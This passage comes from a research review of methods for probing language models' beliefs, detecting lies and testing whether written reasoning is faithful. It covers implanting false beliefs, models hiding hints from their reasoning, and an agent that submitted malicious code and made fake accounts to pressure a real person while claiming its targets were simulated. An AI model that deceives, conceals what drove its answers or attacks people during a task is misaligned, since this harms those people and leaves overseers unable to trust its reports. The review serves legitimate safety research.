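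They then tested how deeply the model held the belief. To test generality, they set tasks where the claim matters but isn't mentioned. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F should use the higher figure when it writes code for a smart oven, and should allow for it when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model to scrutinise its beliefs, asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against it over four turns. Finally, they applied truth probes.

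Editing the network consistently performed poorly. Prompting and training on documents both produced models that used the claims in related tasks. When challenged, the prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the trained models mostly kept it, even when told to think for longer. The trained models abandoned absurd claims more often. One that had learned an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

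Slocum and colleagues trained their truth probe on correctly labeled general knowledge, then tested it on pairs of statements, one matching a false claim implanted in the model and the other matching the truth. For all but the most absurd claims, the probe usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. This is strong evidence that a probe trained on correct labels can still reproduce a model's errors.

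This result isn't yet evidence that the probe found belief. Thousands of documents about baking cakes at 450°F also make that sentence more likely text, so a probe for likelihood would have given the same result. The prompted models add to this doubt, because the probe classified their falsehoods as true as well, even though these models often dropped the claims when challenged. The probe may detect what the model treats as true for the length of a conversation. Or the prompted models may have believed the claims, but weakly. People also abandon beliefs under questioning, and we don't usually infer that they never held them. It's also possible that a challenge gives the model a new instruction that competes with the prompt, in which case we learn little about belief either way when the model drops the claim.

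Slocum and colleagues favour the view that the prompted models knew the claims were false, partly because a stricter probe could tell these claims from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to separate true from false. Unlike the earlier probes, these were trained on data that included implanted falsehoods labelled "false". The table shows how the two kinds of probe treated claims that models had learned from documents.

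| Kind of false claim | Example | Ordinary truth probe | Probe trained to catch implanted falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly classified as true | Missed all of them |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly classified as true | Missed three of five |
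| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly classified as true | Caught |
| Absurd error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often classified as true | Caught |

But they also warn that a probe's ability to distinguish a claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. They found that one of the stricter probes relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so a probe could detect a claim by traces of how the model had learned it. The prompted models gave up their claims when challenged, which is better evidence of a shallow belief than anything the stricter probes found.

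### Playing Darwin

A model can also assert falsehoods because it is playing someone who believed them. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play ten historical figures and five general types from a period. For each character, they wrote 240 claims that are false by present knowledge: 120 that the character would have accepted and 120 on the same topics that the character would have rejected. A model playing Darwin, for example, should accept that light travels through an invisible ether. Because all the claims are false, truth can't explain a difference between the two sets.

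The probe results are on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers made it adopt the identity almost perfectly, but moved the claims that the character believed up by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended them 14% of the time. A more thorough method, which also trains the model to describe itself in character, moved them by 0.12, and the model defended 62% of them. Training on narrowly harmful examples, which can make a model behave badly in general, caused the largest shift. False claims that denied or excused historical atrocities moved by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time.

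Most of the role-play therefore changed the model's statements more than the probe's results. This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' result for prompts, but their prompts were written to convince the model of a claim, whereas these assigned it a role, which can require saying that the ether exists without providing any reason to think so.

After the model was trained on a character's answers, the probe scored the claims that the character believed at 0.43. Training had raised that score by only 0.05, so it must have been about 0.38 before the model played any character, well above the score for ordinary falsehoods. Perhaps the probe scores a claim higher when many people once wrote it down. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

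von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found more direct evidence of this problem. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as an ordinary assistant and some in the role of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Sturgeon and colleagues had presented statements as if a user had written them, but these were the models' own words. Many of eight existing probes failed to separate the true answers from the false ones, especially when both kinds of answer followed a prompt that assigned the character.

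Von Klinski and colleagues built tests in which truth conflicts with another property that a probe might be tracking. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer, 11, in square ones. A probe that scores the 11 higher is tracking obedience to instructions. Another test uses examples that reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer the likely one. Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts together with answers that broke instructions, and it passed them all.

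### Calibration with known truths

Herrmann and Levinstein treat known truths as a starting point for finding a model's mistaken beliefs, much as someone might calibrate a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water and then use it to measure a fever. A critic can reply that the truth labels also determine which pattern in the activations the probe reads, so a probe trained on them will find whatever best predicts truth.

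Slocum and colleagues' two kinds of probe, both trained on correct labels, show when each side is right. The ordinary probe learned from facts on which the model and the researchers presumably agreed, and it followed the model when the model was wrong. Known truths are useful for calibration in this case because they stand in for things the model believes. The stricter probe learned from claims on which the model and the researchers disagreed, labeled according to the researchers' view, and it picked up signs of how the model had learned the claims. Known truths can therefore distort a probe when its training set includes the model's own mistakes. Something similar may be true of mistakes nobody implanted, since Cheang and colleagues found that some of these look much like correct answers inside the model.

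It therefore makes sense to remove a model's mistakes from a probe's training data, but removing them from its test data is harder to defend. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. A default belief can therefore be false, as when a model always names Sydney as Australia's capital. But they discard every question on which the assistant disagrees with the facts, because they want to know whether probes can recover knowledge that the model clearly has. On the remaining questions, the default belief is always true. Their test can show that a probe follows the assistant rather than the flat-earther, but not whether it would still do so when the assistant is wrong.

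The same restriction affects the definition of a lie. In the data used by *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply is a lie if the model has instructions to deceive and wrongly answers a question it otherwise gets right. If a model believed Sydney was Australia's capital and said "Canberra" to deceive someone, it would be saying something it believed was false, but the reply wouldn't count as a lie because it is correct.

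*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tests lie detectors on 13 models that say the opposite of what they believe. Cooney identified the models' hidden beliefs from their written reasoning and checked that the beliefs carried over to other tasks. Detectors that read activations or output probabilities had done well on models that were simply told to lie, but they did much worse on these. A detector that read the written reasoning was still 82% accurate, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up there. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Testing them on more statements known to be true wouldn't change that, because most such statements are also likely and generally accepted. Researchers need more cases like Cooney's, in which they have independent evidence of what the model believes and the belief is not true, likely or generally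 accepted.

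## Whether stated reasoning can be tested for faithfulness without being marked

Cooney identified models' hidden beliefs partly from their written reasoning, which works only if that reasoning is related to what the models then do. Researchers have designed many experiments to test this. An explanation is faithful if it matches whatever produced the answer, so these experiments could in principle be run without knowing the right answer. Most of them use it somewhere, though, and one prominent definition seems to make good reasoning part of faithfulness.

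### Whether faithful reasoning has to be sound

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a chain of thought to be faithful:

- Each step is causally relevant. If researchers could replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- The answer causally depends on the reasoning, and not on some ulterior factor that the reasoning covers up.
- The reasoning is complete, which means that it discloses every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal computation.
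- The reasoning is sound, which means that it meets the appropriate standards of correct reasoning, such as logic or, in a legal case, the law.

They add that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason incorrectly. In the next paragraph they call the four conditions jointly necessary.

Suppose a model adds by keeping only the last digit of each column's total. Asked for 36 + 59, it writes that 6 + 9 = 15, so the last digit is 5; that 3 + 5 = 8, so the first digit is 8; and that the answer is 85. When researchers change the written 5 to a 4, the model answers 84. When they instead change the 8 to a 7, it answers 75. They find nothing else that affects the answer. The steps are therefore relevant, the answer depends on them, and they leave out nothing important, but they are unsound because they drop the carry.

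This reasoning is wrong, but anyone who reads it can predict the model's answers to other sums. It counts as faithful unless the definition of faithfulness requires soundness, in which case nothing the model could write would qualify. Adding "carry the 1" would make the steps sound, but they would then describe a calculation that the model didn't do. A definition that requires soundness is therefore flawed, because it excludes every accurate account of how this model adds.

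Barez and colleagues may mean only that an account of a model's reasoning should be sound when the reasoning itself is. That condition would add nothing, because an accurate account of sound reasoning is already sound. In their own summary, which omits the condition, an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guide the decision. They want soundness because it makes a model's reasoning a useful signal for people. That is closer to what Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls utility, which is whether an explanation helps its users achieve their goals. Sun treats utility, plausibility and faithfulness as separate qualities.

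Leaving out soundness also gives a better account of the triangle example, in which a model writes 16 for the longest side but uses 13 to get the right perimeter of 30. Barez and colleagues list soundness among the conditions this example violates. Yet if the model had used the 16 and answered 33, its reasoning would have been no sounder, but the written 16 would have played a part in the answer. The original reasoning is unfaithful because the 16 doesn't match the 13, and a reader can spot that mismatch without knowing Pythagoras's theorem.

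### Biased prompts

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested models' explanations by biasing the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, they reordered multiple-choice options so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, but their explanations never mentioned the position. When the bias favoured a wrong option, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

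The fall in accuracy shows that the bias influenced the answers, but it is a crude measure of how much. Accuracy stays the same when a model moves from one wrong option to another. A bias towards the right option would raise accuracy, and the explanations could conceal it just as thoroughly. Researchers can detect all these cases without an answer key by comparing each answer with the one the same model gives to an unbiased prompt.

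### Editing the written reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, left the questions unchanged and made four kinds of edit to the model's reasoning. They used eight multiple-choice tests and a model with 175 billion parameters.

In one experiment, researchers cut a model's reasoning short, asked for an answer at once, and checked whether it matched the answer the model gave after its full reasoning. On algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three school science tests, it did so less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the model had usually settled on an answer before it wrote anything.

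Another test was to insert a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and settled on 4.67% from the list. Again, they compared the new answer with the model's original answer, not with the answer key. The inserted sentence had to be false only because the researchers had chosen to insert mistakes. Correcting a step the model had got wrong would also test whether its answer depends on its stated reasoning.

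For the other two edits, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots or had a model reword it, then measured accuracy. The dots gave no improvement over answering directly, and the rewording made little difference. They concluded that written reasoning doesn't help merely by giving the model more time to compute, or by hiding information in its wording. Accuracy is the right measure here because they wanted to explain a gain in accuracy. It would be a poor measure of whether rewording changes answers, because rewording that made ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right would leave the score unchanged.

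The results also show that answers can depend on reasoning that doesn't improve them. On a test of logic, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point, but answers depended on it more than on any other test except algebra. On a test of completing everyday passages, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost 5 points, yet answers depended on it more than in several tests where it helped. Comparisons between tests need some care, though, because a model that can answer without reasoning has less need to depend on it.

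An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. A model that detects an inserted mistake and disregards it, without mentioning it in its written reasoning, gives the same result as one that never used that reasoning. A model might also reach 12 both by recalling that 12 × 12 = 144 and by calculating the square root of 144, so deleting either step from its written reasoning could leave the answer unchanged. Reasoning that a model writes after settling on an answer might still accurately describe how it got there. Barez and colleagues add that a changed answer can mislead too, because the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, and this unfamiliarity may itself affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to find out how the model reasoned.

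### Hints and whether models disclose them

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints to the answer in multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint influenced the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions.

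*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. These included claims that a Stanford professor favoured an option, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that someone had found the answer through unauthorised access to the key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning relied on the hint. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By hint, the rate was lowest for the earlier conversation, at 35.5%, and highest for unauthorised access, at 79.4%.

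Whether the reasoning mentions a hint doesn't depend on which option is right, so Young argues that errors in the answer key can't affect these figures. But the key also determined the hints. Young always hinted at an option the key marked wrong, so the figures describe disclosure only when a hint led a model to such an option. Disclosure may be quite different when a hint helps. Young cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

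The figures also depend on what counts as disclosure. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of influential hints in Young's experiment, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader criterion for acknowledging a hint. On the same responses, a method that looked for key phrases before consulting three other models found disclosure in 82.6% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 69.7%. For hints that gave a professor's opinion, the figures were 97.3% and 53.9%. Faithfulness concerns whether the reasoning relies on that opinion, not merely whether it mentions the professor.

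Measured faithfulness also depends on whether researchers check the reasoning or the final reply. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this gap as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. But a short reply omits most of the reasoning, so some of the gap may come from ordinary summarising.

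### Whether silence about a hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these experiments confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network carries out many computations at once, and a chain of thought has to compress them into a single sequence of words. The hint might be left out as part of that compression, and the rest of the reasoning might still be accurate.

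The simplest version of their own design needs no answer key. They record the model's answer, pick another option at random and add a hint that a Stanford professor thinks that option is right. They studied mainly small models, and examined reasoning that didn't mention a hint that had changed the answer. In many of their settings, replacing this reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it did so in 60%. Omitting the hint therefore doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning had no effect on the answer. In most settings, though, replacing the reasoning left the answer unchanged in most cases.

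Zaman and Srivastava also let each model try the same question many times. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts almost 90% of the time. They see the steady rise with more attempts as evidence of incompleteness, but the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of attempts whatever the cause. A model that mentioned the professor at random in 13% of its attempts would do so at least once in 16 about 89% of the time. When the hint was in the question's metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made little difference for the small models, which suggests that those models almost never disclose such hints.

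Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let *x* be the question and *c* the reasoning that the model writes for it. Let *x*ₕ be the question with the hint and *c*ₕ the reasoning that the model writes for that. If *p* is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

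indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

Suppose the probability is 0.10 when the model is given the plain question and the reasoning it wrote for that question. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Keeping the plain question but using the reasoning written with the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35. With the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for each of the three small models on every test, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore affected the answer and was not just added after the model had decided.

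This answers the objection that the reasoning had no influence, but not the objection that it misleads. Reasoning can pass on the influence of a hint while hiding it, as in Lindsey and colleagues' cosine problem, where Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer of 4. According to Barez and colleagues, the model divided the 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then wrote 0.8 as though it were the cosine it had been asked to find. In the written steps the 0.8 leads to the 4, and deleting it might well change the answer. Only the trace inside the model shows that the 4 came first. A reader needs to know about the suggestion to understand why the model answered 4, but the written steps leave it out and, worse, give a false account of where the 0.8 came from.

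A model's failure to mention a hint could therefore reflect any of several faults. *Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes some of them. The hint could push the model into reasoning that it would immediately see as flawed without the hint, or add a slight bias that builds up mostly unnoticed. It could act early, when the model frames the question, or late, when the model weighs the evidence. The paper proposes restarting the model from different points in its reasoning to see how the final answers change. Researchers can locate the hint's influence this way without an answer key, but they would still have to judge the reasoning to call it flawed.

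### Answers that contradict each other

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding hints or editing anything. They asked a model pairs of questions separately, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" If X and Y differ in size, exactly one answer should be yes.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, answered no 99% of the time when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and 63% of the time when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. Its stated reason was that India is in the northern hemisphere for the first answer, and that "south of" means little for places on different continents for the second. Neither explanation included the fact that the order of the places made a difference.

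They scored 4,834 pairs for 15 models, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across all questions of that type, and it did worse on the question whose right answer went against that leaning. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length, had the lowest, at 0.04% (two pairs).

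These rules are stated in terms of accuracy but can be applied without knowing the right answers. Suppose every answer is yes or no, and let *a* be the share of yes answers to one question and *b* the share to its reverse. If the right answers are yes and then no, the model's accuracy is *a* on the first and 1 − *b* on the second, a difference of |*a* + *b* − 1|. If they are no and then yes, the accuracies are 1 − *a* and *b*, and the difference is the same. For the river and the salt flat, *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.37, so the difference is 0.62 whichever place is further south. The rule about which question the model does worse on likewise requires only that the model lean the same way on this pair as on others of its type. The researchers did need to know that X and Y were not equal to build the pairs. They also had to remove ambiguous questions, which lowered the rates from between 3.2%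 and 19.6% to between 0.04% and 13.5%.

Contradictory answers show that something is wrong, but the reasoning may still be faithful. The wording of a question might affect which facts the model recalls, and each piece of reasoning might then accurately report what the model used. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they report as evidence against it that in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs the model used the same facts both times and changed only its argument. They also found that probes could partly detect the leaning towards yes or no before the reasoning began. But in a median of 52% of the pairs, only the facts changed, and differences in recall could still explain those. Even a model that switches arguments could be reporting each one faithfully.

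### Illogical steps in right answers

In another experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues relied heavily on judging correctness. They gave six models problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, and looked for steps that were clearly illogical but led to the right answer. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* there are positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* such that 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1 and tried one combination for *n* = 2, which failed. It then claimed that careful examination showed no solutions for any *n* greater than 1, though its response contained no such examination. Its final answer, *n* = 1, was correct.

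If the written steps were how the model got its answer, such a bad step should not have led to a good one, so the model probably got the answer another way. The researchers discarded wrong answers because a bad step followed by a wrong answer is more likely to be a genuine mistake. They also left out problems whose answers are easy to guess.

The argument is only as strong as its assumption that bad reasoning seldom gives right answers. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s has used an invalid method, but it is the method they wrote down, and the answer is right. Claude may likewise have generalised from one failed case, as its steps suggest, and been lucky. Its claim to have examined the problem carefully would still be false, but someone could establish that by checking whether it did so, without marking the answer.

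Arcuschin and colleagues also found that the strongest models called the same steps illogical when asked about them in a separate conversation. When the researchers reran problems on which they had confirmed such shortcuts, the models took shortcuts again 65% of the time, compared with 18.8% in general. This repetition makes random slips unlikely, but it doesn't show that a model recognised the flaw while writing. A model with a habit of hasty generalisation would also repeat itself.

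### Inserting an argument for the wrong answer

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, explicitly separate faithfulness from accuracy. They insert a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning, as though the model had written it, and let the model continue. The model passes if it meets two conditions. The first, stance consistency, requires its reasoning, explanation and answer to support the same conclusion, unless it openly identifies what was wrong with an earlier part. The model must meet this condition both with and without the inserted argument. The second, causal influence, requires the insertion to change either the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its final answer.

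Suppose a model normally reasons that 36 + 59 is 95, and researchers insert an argument for 85 into its reasoning. The table applies the two conditions to some of the ways the model might continue.

| The model's own reasoning then concludes | Final answer | Consistent? | Influenced? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 85 | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| 85 | 95, without comment | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
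| 85 | 95, noting that the reasoning dropped a carry | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| 95, noting that the inserted argument dropped a carry | 95 | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

The top row shows a wrong answer that counts as faithful, and the row below it shows a right answer that doesn't, so the verdicts are not marks for correctness. In the bottom row, the model openly rejects a bad argument and gives its usual answer. It fails because the argument did not change its answer, even though its reasoning may have been entirely faithful. Because every inserted argument supports a wrong answer, this rule disadvantages models that are good at spotting mistakes.

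Han and colleagues evaluated outputs from 12 models on 7,186 problems in seven subjects and found that 49.7% were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B had the highest share of faithful outputs, at 73.3%, and Magistral-Small had the lowest, at 26.1%. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, as in the second row, and they were most common in mathematics and programming. In two model families, further training that rewarded correct answers lowered faithfulness scores, in one case from 60% to 46%. Han and colleagues suggest that such rewards let a model reach the right answer through reasoning that doesn't support it.

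Correctness enters this design in two other places. First, the design excludes any problem on which the model already agreed with the flawed argument, which removes some of the model's own mistakes. Second, in programming, the final answer's stance is determined by running the code. A program counts as "correct" if it passes every test and "incorrect" otherwise. The other subjects only require identifying which answer the text supports.

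### Looking for shared concepts inside the model

All these experiments except the cosine trace treat the model mainly as something that reads and writes text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside five models instead. They had each model answer a question directly and then answer it again after writing out its reasoning. With a sparse autoencoder, they identified the features, which they call concepts, that were active at the point of answering both times. They then removed these from the direct run and measured

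Δ*p* = *p*(answer) before removal − *p*(answer) after removal

The test uses whatever answer the model gave, so a model that answered 85 would be tested on 85. A large Δ*p* means that the answer depended on the shared concepts. Removing the same number of other active concepts, chosen at random, made almost no difference. The effect was usually largest in the middle to late layers. The overlap between the concepts in the two runs poorly predicted how much they affected the answer, and some concepts with large effects did not appear in the written reasoning.

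This method cleanly tests for causes without an answer key, but it may not be testing the reasoning. Wang and colleagues used only questions where the direct answer and the reasoned answer agreed, so both runs end in the same answer. The two runs could therefore share concepts that represent that answer, and removing those concepts would lower its probability whatever the model had written. The restriction also excludes every question on which reasoning changed the model's answer, where the written steps are most likely to have had an effect.

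### Changing the evidence behind a justification

A stated justification can also be tested by removing the grounds for it. The UK AI Security Institute did this after agents running on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code during an evaluation and created fake accounts to pressure a person into approving it. *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, in The Indian Express, reports that the institute gave the model a summary of its actions, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The model kept attacking as often as before, and often justified this by concluding that its targets were simulated.

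One could read this as a faithful report of a stubborn belief: the model thought the targets were simulated, acted on that, and ignored evidence against it. That reading is harder to apply to other cases, where the model agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. Its action there plainly did not depend on its stated judgement. The institute also noticed that the model mistook real targets for simulated ones but never the reverse. Someone has to know which targets were real to see that pattern, but not to see that changing the evidence left the behaviour unchanged.

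There may be less written reasoning to test in future. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and Inc. Russia describes a similar finding by OpenAI.

### Where each design uses the right answer

| Design | What it measures | Where correctness enters |
|---|---|---|
| Biased prompts (Turpin and colleagues) | Whether explanations mention a bias that affected the answers | In measuring the bias by lost accuracy, which a comparison with unbiased answers would avoid |
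| Shortened reasoning and inserted mistakes (Lanham and colleagues) | Whether the answer changes with the written steps | Only in making the inserted sentence false |
| Dots and rewording (Lanham and colleagues) | Whether computing time or phrasing explains the benefit of reasoning | In the score |
| Hints towards wrong options (Young) | Whether the reasoning discloses a hint that changed the answer | In choosing the hints |
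| Hint from a professor towards any other option (Zaman and Srivastava) | How much of the hint's effect passes through the reasoning | Nowhere |
| Tracing a hinted answer (Lindsey and colleagues) | Where a written step came from | Nowhere |
| Reversed questions (Arcuschin and colleagues) | Whether a model systematically contradicts itself | In building the pairs, and in scoring rules that could do without it |
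| Illogical steps in Putnam solutions (Arcuschin and colleagues) | Whether a right answer follows a step that doesn't support it | In selecting the answers and in judging the steps |
| Inserted arguments (Han and colleagues) | Whether reasoning and answer agree and respond to the insertion | In the choice of argument, the excluded problems and the programming scores |
| Removing shared concepts (Wang and colleagues) | Whether the answer depends on concepts active with and without reasoning | Nowhere |
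| Edited evidence (UK AI Security Institute) | Whether behaviour changes when a justification loses its support | Only in calling the justification mistaken |

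## How accuracy distorts measures of faithfulness

Faithfulness and correctness are distinct, but a score meant to measure faithfulness may still depend heavily on how often a model is right, even if computing the score doesn't require an answer key. Researchers can distort the score further by discarding wrong answers before computing it.

### Agreement with and without written reasoning

Lanham and colleagues also used a quicker measure of faithfulness than editing the model's written reasoning. They asked each question twice, once letting the model reason in writing and once requiring an immediate answer, and counted how often the two answers agreed. They treated agreement as a sign of unfaithfulness, because a model that gives the same answer either way presumably didn't need the reasoning. Among models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the one with 13 billion seemed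 the most faithful. They concluded that only models at a certain level of capability, and not above it, seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on three openly available families of models. They noticed that some very small models agreed with themselves almost always. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, gave the same answer on over 99% of algebra questions but got only a quarter of them right. It was mostly choosing the same letter whatever the question. To correct for this habit, they shuffled the answer options, asked again without reasoning, and counted how often the model kept its letter. The corrected score is

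(share of questions with the same answer with and without reasoning) / (share with the same letter before and after shuffling)

A model that always answers A agrees with itself every time and always keeps its letter, so it scores 1/1 = 1. A model that always finds the right one of four options also agrees with itself every time, but it keeps its letter only when the right answer stays in place, about a quarter of the time. It scores 1/0.25 = 4, so it counts as much less faithful.

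After the correction, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the score across models and tests, up from 2.5%, and more accurate models appeared less faithful. Bentham and colleagues doubted that a more accurate model's reasoning is automatically less faithful and warned against using the score to measure faithfulness.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the correlation. If a question has one right answer, a model that gets it right both with and without reasoning gives the same answer both times. On a test of easy science questions, the largest Llama 2 model was right about 92% of the time in each condition. Even if its errors never fell on the same questions, they would affect only about 16% of the test, so its answers had to match on at least 84%. They matched on 92%. On algebra questions, where its accuracy was 26% without reasoning and 35% with it, its answers matched only 39%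 of the time.

The correction also adds a link with accuracy, since a model that follows the right answer to a new position has to change its letter. But this explains only part of the link. When Bentham and colleagues ordered the options differently in the two runs and counted matching answers without dividing by anything, accuracy still accounted for 86% of the variation.

They suggested that capable models may internally store the information that appears in their written steps, and use it even when they write nothing down. Researchers could test this by altering the stored information and checking whether the answer changes. Tutek and colleagues later developed a similar test, which makes a model unlearn the content of individual reasoning steps. However, according to Sun, Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the results substantially,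 so the test may partly measure damage from the unlearning.

### Later evidence on accuracy and faithfulness

Later studies disagree about how closely faithfulness and accuracy are related. Han and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which collects model responses that people labelled faithful or unfaithful, also reports that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily come with better faithfulness.

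But Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found a strong link when they looked at the individual responses in the same collection.

| Answer | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Angdembay and colleagues measured how well various signals detect unfaithful reasoning by how often each signal ranks an unfaithful response above a faithful one, where 0.5 is chance. Knowing that the answer was wrong scored 0.696, and none of the purpose-built metrics did better. One metric removes each written step in turn and treats a response as more faithful the more the model's confidence in its answer changes. It scored 0.349, which is worse than chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again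 when a step is missing. Lanham and colleagues' quicker score has a similar problem, because it rates a model as less faithful if it can do without its written steps.

None of the metrics did detectably better than chance on wrong answers alone. A language model acting as judge scored 0.679 on wrong answers and 0.830 on right ones. A detector that seems to work on a mix of right and wrong answers may therefore be detecting wrong answers, and may do little to distinguish honest mistakes from unfaithful ones.

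Some of this link may come from the labels. The people who labelled the responses had to judge what caused each answer largely from the text, and they may have been more likely to call reasoning unfaithful when the answer was wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against relying on human judgements of faithfulness applies here.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) avoid such labels in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. They identify which earlier steps support each written step, then measure how much the model's prediction of that step depends on any others. The more it depends on them, the less faithful they consider it. Their measure was only weakly or inconsistently associated with correctness, although unfaithful answers consistently came with greater uncertainty. But their definition assumes that each step can be derived from the problem and some set of earlier steps. It is unclear how it applies to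 a model that drops the carry and gives 85 for 36 + 59, since nothing in the problem supports that step.

### Keeping only the right answers

Other distortions come from the choice of which responses to score. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) worked out what happens when researchers edit a model's reasoning, check whether the answer changes as it should, and report the result only for questions the model originally got right.

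Let *A* be 1 if the answer changes appropriately after the edit and 0 if it doesn't. Let *C* be 1 if the original answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Writing E for an average over all cases, the two possible scores are

correct-only score = E[*AC*] / E[*C*]

all-case score = E[*A*]

Subtracting the all-case score from the correct-only score gives

gap = E[*AC*]/E[*C*] − E[*A*] = (E[*AC*] − E[*A*]E[*C*]) / E[*C*] = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1)

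The numerator is the covariance of *A* and *C*, which is positive if the model complies with edits more often on questions it got right. The denominator is the model's accuracy. This follows from algebra, without assumptions about how the model works.

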